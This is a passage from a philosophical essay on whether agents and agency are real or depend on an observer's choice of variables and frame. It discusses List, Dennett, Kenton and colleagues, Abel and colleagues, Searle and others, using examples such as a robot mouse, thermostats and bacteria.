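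The article's more general point is that only one future is possible if we hold fixed the laws of physics and every physical fact about the past. List has to leave out some of these facts, and the article criticizes him for not saying so openly or justifying it. His definition does specify that it holds fixed the past as described at the agent's level, but this doesn't by itself justify ignoring the other facts.

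List replies that his opponents make a category mistake by mixing physical facts with claims about what an agent can do. *No Easy Compatibilism* answers that their argument can be stated in purely physical terms. If nobody has a choice about any physical fact, and the physical facts determine what people do, then nobody has a choice about what people do. It is also not a mistake to ask whether someone has a choice about a physical fact, since a person who presses a button may decide whether there is an electron in a particle collider.

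List also considers the view that psychology and decision theory need options only in the sense that we don't know what the agent will do. He finds this more complicated and revisionary than taking the theories literally, as describing options the agent really has. *No Easy Compatibilism* rightly disputes this. A theory can compare the results of two actions without implying that the agent could have done either, given everything about the past.

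List said that someone could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent's level. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) presents a probabilistic model intended to show this, using assumptions he thinks List must accept. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, also calls List's approach questionable, but favours another view on which free will requires a different kind of possibility from the one determinism excludes.

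Rovelli uses branching histories very similar to List's to describe agents, but interprets them differently. In his view, agency "refers to a manner of description" of events, and we call something an agent when we ignore some of the physical links that explain its behaviour. He counts a meteorite as an agent, in the widest sense, if we study its effect on the Moon without asking where it came from.

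"Missing information" doesn't quite describe the problem, because even someone who knew the position of every particle would agree that "pausing" is compatible with heading either way. That depends on the laws and on what "pausing" means. But she would also know that this particular mouse is about to head right. List's alternatives are objective, but they don't remain open when every fact about the past is fixed, as his opponents require.

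Agents could be real even if List is wrong about alternatives. Describing the pattern in the Game of Life as a chess player would be just as useful for prediction if it had only one possible move at the level of chess.

### Useful, indispensable and true

A description can be useful without being indispensable. For example, astronomers can describe an eclipse with the Earth at the centre, but they don't have to. Even an indispensable description may not be literally true. Engineers can hardly do without treating water as a continuous substance, although it consists of separate molecules. The authors discussed here therefore need different steps to argue from the success of agent descriptions to the reality of agents.

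| | Where the argument starts | The step to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Beliefs and wants predict behaviour well at little cost | A pattern is real if it gives a shorter description of the data |
| Ladyman and Ross | Agents help us predict and keep track of things that we would otherwise miss | To exist is to be a pattern of this kind |
| Wallace | Theories that include agents explain and predict well | Large-scale things exist if successful theories include them |
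| List | The best explanations of behaviour can't do without agents | We should take such explanations at face value |

Dennett assumes the least. He claims only that nobody has found anything as good as agent descriptions for everyday prediction, not that they are irreplaceable. Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better that people will abandon talk of beliefs. Dennett accepts that this could happen, but points out that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to use. However, he allows two conflicting accounts of what somebody believes to be equally real, so his argument doesn't give us a single true account.

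List needs the strongest conclusion, since he wants statements about agents and their options to be literally true. The water example is a problem for inferring that a description is true because we can't do without it, since we sometimes can't do without a description we know to be false. Dennett gives a similar example from economics, where theorists find it useful to assume that traders are perfectly rational and have perfect information. Even if economists could never do without this assumption, that would be no reason to think such traders exist.

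The same is true of a model in which the mouse always makes the best choice. A better candidate for literal truth is the claim that the mouse usually goes where it has learned to expect cheese and will change direction if somebody keeps the cheese somewhere else for long enough. This claim allows for the mouse's mistakes, and an experiment could refute it.

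## Whether agency depends on the observer

Somebody has to choose to describe the world in terms of mice, directions and cheese, even if it is literally true that a mouse usually goes where it has learned to expect cheese. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in *Discovering Agents* that their labels are meaningful only relative to the variables in the model. If a modeller leaves out a utility, their procedure labels its direct causes as utilities instead, and if she leaves out a decision, it labels the direct effects of that decision as decisions.

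In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds it, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. Three modellers who include different variables in their models get different labels.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
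| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If a modeller includes every variable, she finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint looks like the decision. If she leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale changes which thermometer gets built, so the thermometer looks like the decision. If she leaves out correctness, the designer seems to aim at a particular kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable, and the results don't contradict one another. The thermometer's mechanism, for instance, is the way the builder turns blueprints into thermometers in the full model, but only how likely each kind of thermometer is in the model without the blueprint.

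The same thing happens to the mouse if a modeller records only where it ends up and whether it eats. The mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time when the cheese is usually there, and 25% of the time after somebody moves the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's position a decision. Anyone with the full model can calculate these numbers, but they aren't enough to reconstruct it. A mouse on a dry floor that picked the better side only 75% of the time would produce the same numbers as one that always picks it and sometimes slips.

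In these examples, every model contains an agent, and the models differ only in which variables get which labels. The choice of variables can also remove the agent from the model, as when a modeller treats the cheese's location as something the mouse sees instead of as a mechanism.

### Four conditions and a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that anyone measuring a system's agency must do so relative to a reference frame. They start from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde in *Defining Agency* (2009), under which an agent defines its own individuality, is an active source of activity in its environment, and regulates this activity according to norms. Abel and colleagues split the third condition into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which makes four conditions. A reference frame is a set of commitments, one for each condition.

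| Condition | What the frame supplies | Example from Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | A person's stick may be inside or outside the agent |
| Source of action | Something to judge causes by, such as a set of causal variables | A wall falls over, but the push came from a wrecking ball |
| Normativity | A principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
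| Adaptivity | A choice of which changes in behaviour count | A policy that always gives the same output for the same input may count as adaptive or as fixed |

In "Agency Is Frame-Dependent", Abel et al. conclude that agency depends on the frame because each of its conditions does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof, although they suspect that the field already has the building blocks for both.

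The four claims alone don't show that agency depends on the frame. Whether a ball is moving left depends on the frame, and so does whether it is moving right, but it isn't moving both left and right in any frame. The conclusion does follow if we can change the commitment about adaptivity without changing the others. Suppose a system meets all four conditions in some frame. If we then decide that no change in behaviour counts as adaptation, the system is no longer an agent. So the argument works if a frame can contain any commitment, even an unreasonable one.

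### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The choice of frame isn't arbitrary just because several choices are possible, though Abel and colleagues repeatedly call it arbitrary. Two doctors might disagree about whether a fever starts at 37.5 or 38 degrees, and perhaps neither is uniquely right. But the patient's temperature doesn't depend on the threshold they choose, and a threshold of 30 degrees would be useless because it would count every healthy person as feverish.

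Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can draw a boundary around any collection of things. Someone may find it useful to treat a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp as one "workplace", but nothing in these objects sets them apart from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, not just be distinguished by an observer. Abel and colleagues leave this requirement out. To show that the original condition is frame-dependent, they would have to show that whether a bacterium builds and maintains its own membrane depends on the frame.

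Even without this requirement, some boundaries may be better than others. Bourrat explains that Krakauer and colleagues grade boundaries by how well the system's current state predicts its future state. Their method also requires choosing a penalty for size, but someone could give reasons for that choice.

On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' statement that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues don't call that choice arbitrary, and they give advice on how to make it. Barandiaran and colleagues respond differently when criteria disagree. If the source of an action is whatever provides the energy, a bird that flaps its wings clearly acts, but a gliding bird is a doubtful case because the wind carries it. They treat this as a weakness of the energy criterion, since the bird steers with small movements, rather than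 concluding that gliding is an action in one frame and not in another.

The commitments about goals and adaptation are partly decisions about what "goal" and "adaptation" mean. Abel and colleagues are right that we can describe any system as if it had a goal, so we need a principle to exclude meaningless goals. But whether a shape is a triangle also depends on what we count as a triangle, and we don't conclude from this that triangles are frame-dependent. If a frame can include the definition of "goal", every property is frame-dependent, and calling agency frame-dependent doesn't distinguish it from other properties.

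Abel and colleagues support their claim about adaptivity with a 1963 remark by Lotfi Zadeh that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. This suggests that people who disagree about whether the robot mouse is "adaptive" can settle the disagreement by specifying which part of it adapts to what. With its fixed program "go where the smell is", the mouse adapts its direction to the smell but doesn't adapt its rule to the ice, and both statements are true in any frame. Kenton and colleagues' test is specific in this way, since it checks whether the decision rule responds to changed consequences.

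Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one could choose the frame that predicts or explains best. If that principle is defensible, the choice isn't arbitrary. Their argument still supports the more modest conclusion that nobody can measure a system's agency without first specifying a boundary, some variables and a standard.

### Frames without observers

The term "reference frame" comes from physics. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Velocity depends on the frame but not on an observer. Someone on the platform can calculate her velocity relative to the train, but it would be the same if nobody calculated it. Some facts are the same in both frames, such as that she is moving 1 metre per second faster than the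 people in their seats.

Nobody has a similar rule for translating agency from one frame to another, so we don't know in general which facts about agents stay the same. When the frames are sets of variables, translation may also work in only one direction, as it did for the mouse's position.

The philosopher John Searle used "observer-relative" for a different kind of dependence. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he contrasted an object's mass, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, with its being a screwdriver, which depends on people making or using it as one. Observer-relative facts can still be objective, in that people can be wrong about them. A banknote is money only because people accept it as such, but someone who says it isn't money is mistaken.

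Some features of a firm depend on how people regard it, and others don't. It can sign contracts only because people treat it as a legal person. But if it raises its prices whenever its costs rise, it does so whether or not anybody thinks of it as an agent.

Searle thought that some agency doesn't depend on the observer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguished a person who is literally thirsty from a lawn that we call thirsty because it needs water. On his view, a thermostat's goal is like the lawn's thirst, whereas people and many animals really want things. However, he thought that functions do depend on the observer. Biologists can discover that the heart pumps blood, but they can call this its function only if they assume a standard, such as the value of survival.

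Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, think that some standards of success belong to the system itself. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that helps to sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with its environment. A bacterium's standard of success would then come from what it needs to persist. Searle could answer that persisting is just another effect of the bacterium's behaviour until somebody values it. Experiments can show which behaviours keep the bacterium alive, but they wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides would accept the results.

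In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agents relative to a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of observable variables. Agency therefore depends on the level chosen, but not on anybody's attitudes. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

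The robot mouse that remembers its last twenty attempts can therefore meet the last condition at a level of description that includes only smells, directions and meals, but not at one that also includes its program and memory. Its owner's opinion of it doesn't affect whether it meets the condition at either level.

### Agents as places where we stop asking

Rovelli gives the observer a larger role in *Agency in Physics*. Physicists often describe what happens when somebody acts on a system, for example that a gas gets hotter if someone compresses it. Rovelli points out that they could equally say that the gas gets hotter whenever anything compresses it, whether that is a person pushing a piston or wind pushing a mass of air down a mountainside. We can also do the reverse and describe any regularity of this kind as the response to an agent. The agent is then just where our account begins,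 because we aren't interested in what made it act.

Rovelli separates this very wide notion from narrower ones. He calls a computer that controls a door an internal agent, because we could reconstruct why it opens the door. A man who decides whether to open the door is an independent agent, because what goes on inside him is too complex for us to reconstruct.

On this definition, whether somebody is an independent agent depends on what we can find out. If neuroscientists learned to reconstruct the man's decisions, he would become an internal agent like the computer, although nothing about him had changed. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't have this consequence, because the mouse would still change direction when the cheese moved even if we knew exactly how its brain worked. Ignoring the causes of its behaviour may be part of how we usually talk about agents, but the mouse's response doesn't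 depend on our ignoring them.

Even for Rovelli, what counts as a macroscopic variable depends only partly on the observer. He describes macroscopic variables as ones that we have access to and whose behaviour we can roughly predict without using any others. Our access to the variables depends on us, but whether they are enough to predict their future behaviour does not.

Barzegar and colleagues object that if agency covers every interacting system, one may wonder why we need the notion in addition to "interaction". Their definition requires an agent to model its surroundings and use the model in later interactions, although just sorting inputs into categories counts as modelling. They call this account perspectival. An atom can qualify as an agent if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing, because something without parts has no structure for organising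 information.

The atom example doesn't seem to show that agency depends on a perspective. An atom has parts whether or not a theory mentions them. If those parts organise information, they do so even when a theory treats the atom as a single thing and therefore can't represent it.

### What limits the choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues give several rules for choosing variables:

- Variables should represent things the modeller is concerned with.
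- It must be clear how to measure and set each variable.
- A variable's possible values must cover every case without overlapping.
- No value of one variable may rule out a value of another.

The last rule excludes a model that contains LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together. The rule about measuring and setting excludes a variable for whether the rock wants to block the pipe, unless someone can explain how to change what the rock wants.

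These rules exclude many bad models, but the first one refers to the modeller's interests. Someone studying how floors wear out might include only the mouse's weight and the floor's condition. Her model contains no agent, and there is nothing wrong with it. But it implies only that neither of its variables is a decision, so it doesn't contradict the model with the cheese.

One could therefore make agency independent of the observer by saying that a system contains an agent if at least one acceptable model of it does. The person who studied the floor would then have left out an agent that existed whatever variables she chose. It is hard to say which models are acceptable, because with arbitrarily complex maps one could find an agent almost anywhere. Researchers would still have to choose a standard, but they could defend it, for example by showing that the models that meet it also work on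 cases that weren't used to build them.

One could also look for verdicts that stay the same under many coarse-grainings. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton says he expects the presence of agency to be robust to coarse-graining, but not the exact number of agents or which variables are decisions and utilities. He says he has no results on this. The example of the actor and the critic shows that the number of agents can change.

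No system contains an agent under every coarse-graining. The procedure identifies an agent only when one variable's mechanism responds to changes in another's. A model with a single variable therefore contains no agents, and neither does a model of a mouse's particles in which the laws never change.

Kenton and colleagues' slot-machine example also seems to be an exception. The procedure finds an agent in the merged graph but would find none in the detailed graph, where changing the machines doesn't change the program's later rule if the first payout is held fixed.

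A system could still count as an agent across a range of models that are neither too detailed nor too coarse. If the range is wide, whether the system counts as an agent depends little on who chose the model. The range seems wide for the mouse. We could describe its position in centimetres or as "left" and "right", or add variables for its legs, and it would still respond when the cheese moved. Nobody has worked out how to measure the width of such a range, or how to count models so that trivial variations don't make it look wider than it is.

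### Systems that do their own coarse-graining

Some of the systems we model also coarse-grain. A thermostat's metal strip groups arrangements of air molecules much as we do when we use the word "temperature". The mouse's nose and brain similarly treat many arrangements of scent molecules as "cheese on the right". We can test this by changing the arrangement while keeping the smell's strength and direction the same. If the mouse behaves as before, our variable matches a distinction the mouse itself makes.

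Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, suggests that the components of many adaptive systems collectively estimate large-scale properties of their surroundings and adjust their behaviour to the estimates. Flack proposes that simple feedback becomes downward causation when this happens. Suppose that drivers choose their route after hearing the average speed of traffic on a bridge. Their cars determine the average, and the report of it affects where they drive next. An observer who left the average out of her model would miss something the drivers respond to.

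Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, define agency by the difference between a system's own coarse-graining and an observer's. They also require the system's large-scale variables to constrain its parts in turn. Their example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which suppresses genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This is good evidence that the bacteria themselves use temperature to predict oxygen levels, and that the connection isn't just an interpretation by biologists.

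Some of their verdicts are as follows.

| System | Coarse-grains for itself | The result constrains its parts | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed | No | Yes | No |
| Neural network that only compresses data | Yes | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Fully |

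The angle of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed and hardly at all on what each molecule of the engine is doing, which looks like the grouping that a thermostat does. Horibe and Suzuki say the governor fails to coarse-grain because it works by direct physical coupling, but it isn't obvious why that would rule out coarse-graining.

The two middle columns don't distinguish the language model from the bacterium, because their entries are the same. Horibe and Suzuki distinguish them by where the goal comes from. People set the language model's training objective, whereas the bacterium's organisation serves to maintain the bacterium. In Horibe and Suzuki's formulation, an agent must sustain a gap between its own dynamics and an observer's model of those dynamics.

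This makes the definition depend on the observer again, since the size of the gap depends partly on how good the observer's model is. Horibe and Suzuki reply that even a perfect match wouldn't settle whether the system is an agent, because that depends on the process that generated the system's dynamics. But if agency depends on that process, the definition doesn't need the gap.

They also concede that the information-theoretic measures they would use to study such systems are external evaluations. This is less of a problem than it may sound, because a property measured from outside can still belong to the system, as a fever belongs to the patient whose temperature is taken.

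Internal coarse-graining gives a modeller a reason to prefer some variables to others, but it doesn't show that the system is an agent. A thermostat's metal strip, for example, responds to temperature but doesn't adapt when somebody rewires the heater.

### What makes the observer an agent

If a mouse is an agent only because an observer interprets it as one, what makes the observer an agent? Barandiaran and colleagues raise the same problem about individuality. If an agent is distinct from its surroundings only because an observer separates them, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that an organism has its own identity, whereas an artefact gets its identity from people. Their solution is to require that an agent be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer.

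The regress assumes that nothing is an agent unless somebody interprets it as one, and that only agents can interpret. Frame-dependence doesn't imply either assumption. A computer program could carry out Kenton and colleagues' experiments on a simulated mouse and print the labels, and we wouldn't first have to decide whether the program was an agent. What the mouse would do if the cheese moved also doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the experiments. The regress is therefore an objection to the view that a mouse becomes an agent when somebody treats it as one, but not to Abel and colleagues' main claim or to Floridi and Sanders.

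Someone who holds that view might reply that people interpret each other. Suppose Anna is an agent only because Ben interprets her as one, and Ben is an agent only because Anna interprets him as one. It is consistent that both are agents, but equally consistent that neither is, because then neither can interpret the other. The account gives no reason to prefer either answer, and it would apply just as well to two rocks. Money also depends on what people accept, but it doesn't have this problem because people can have attitudes before there is any money.

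Searle avoids the regress by holding that some wants are not observer-relative, so the chain of interpreters ends with people who really want and believe things. On his view, agency in the full sense therefore doesn't depend on an interpreter.

Barzegar and colleagues face a similar worry. They define an agent by its models, but they also think that a model represents something only because an agent uses it to act. They deny that this is circular, because the agent's actions determine what a model represents, not what a model is. This reply works if we can identify a model before we know whether anything uses it to represent the world. That seems possible for a bacterium. An experimenter could find that many different mixtures of chemicals put the bacterium into one of a few internal states, and that these states affect how it swims, without assuming that the bacterium represents anything.

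The person who chose the variables for the mouse would pass the same test as the mouse. If she found out that her model no longer predicted where the mouse went, she would choose different variables. To say this, we have to describe her with our own variables, such as which model she uses and whether its predictions are correct. But she would be just as ready to change her model if nobody described her.
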